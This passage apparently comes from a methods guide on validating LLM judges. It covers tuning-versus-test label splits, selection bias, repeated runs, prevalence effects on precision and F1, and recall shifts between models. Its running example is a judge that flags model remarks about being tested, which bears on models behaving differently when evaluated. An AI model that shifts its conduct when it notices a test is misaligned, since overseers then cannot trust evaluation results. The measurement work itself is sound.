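Researchers who revise a judge to fit the hand labels need fresh labels to test it. Arawjo (2026) observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that evaluation tools rarely separate the labels used to adjust a judge from those used to validate it, although machine-learning researchers routinely keep validation and test data apart.

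Choosing the prompt that scores best can make the judge look noticeably more accurate than it is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true recall of 80%, and researchers test them on the same 50 real cases. If the prompts' errors were independent, the highest measured recall would average about 89%. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller. It can be larger if researchers rewrite the prompt to fix particular mistakes or include labelled traces in it as examples.

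When misses are rare, splitting the labelled traces between tuning and the final test makes the recall estimate much less precise. If the labellers use 100 of the 200 cleared traces for tuning and find no misses in the other 100, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on recall is 57%, compared with 72% if they test on all 200 and find none. Tuning does not need a random sample, so a better plan is to tune the judge on planted cases or traces found by keyword search and keep the whole random sample for the test.

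### Repeated runs of the same judge

A judge may give a different verdict when run again on the same trace. Suppose it always flags 400 of the 545 real cases, never flags 45, and flags each of the other 100 half the time. Recall will usually be within two percentage points of 82.6%, but the verdict will change on about 50 real cases between any two runs. The strata and weights come from one run, so researchers should save that run's verdicts and use them in the calculation.

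Running the judge repeatedly removes only part of its error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A majority vote reduces random variation between runs, but it keeps any mistake that the judge makes in nearly every run.

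### A new model or a different prevalence

After checking a judge on one set of traces, researchers often use it on others. If the behaviour becomes more or less common but the judge handles each kind of trace as before, recall and specificity stay the same while the other measures change:

| Measure | Prevalence 0.5% | Prevalence 5.45% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
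| Specificity | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 44% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Omission rate | 0.09% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Overall agreement | 99.4% | 98.6% | 96.1% |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also changes with the share of positives. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested classifiers that decide whether two company names belong to the same corporate group. In one part of the test, 97.3% of pairs matched, and in another, 10.2% did. A classifier that always answered yes would have an F1 of 98.6% on the first part and 18.5% on the second. The study therefore reports recall for each part separately.

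Recall changes if the new traces contain a different mix of cases. Suppose the 545 real cases include 400 explicit remarks about being tested, of which the judge flags 95%, and 145 vague ones, of which it flags 48%. Overall recall is 82.6%. If another model makes 145 explicit remarks and 400 vague ones, prevalence is unchanged but recall falls to about 61%. Kaur makes the general point for safety tests that finding no failures in one set of prompts places no limit on the failure rate in another, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. An interval for recall on the old traces therefore does not apply to the new ones without fresh labels.

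Comparisons between models can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two models each show the behaviour in 545 of 10,000 traces, but the judge's recall is 82.6% for one and 70% for the other. With 50 false alarms for each, the judge flags 500 traces from the first model and about 431 from the second, so the second appears to show the behaviour 14% less often. Arawjo warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. He instead recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a hand-labelled sample to estimate the judge's bias and correct the comparison. In this example, the sample must include traces from both models.
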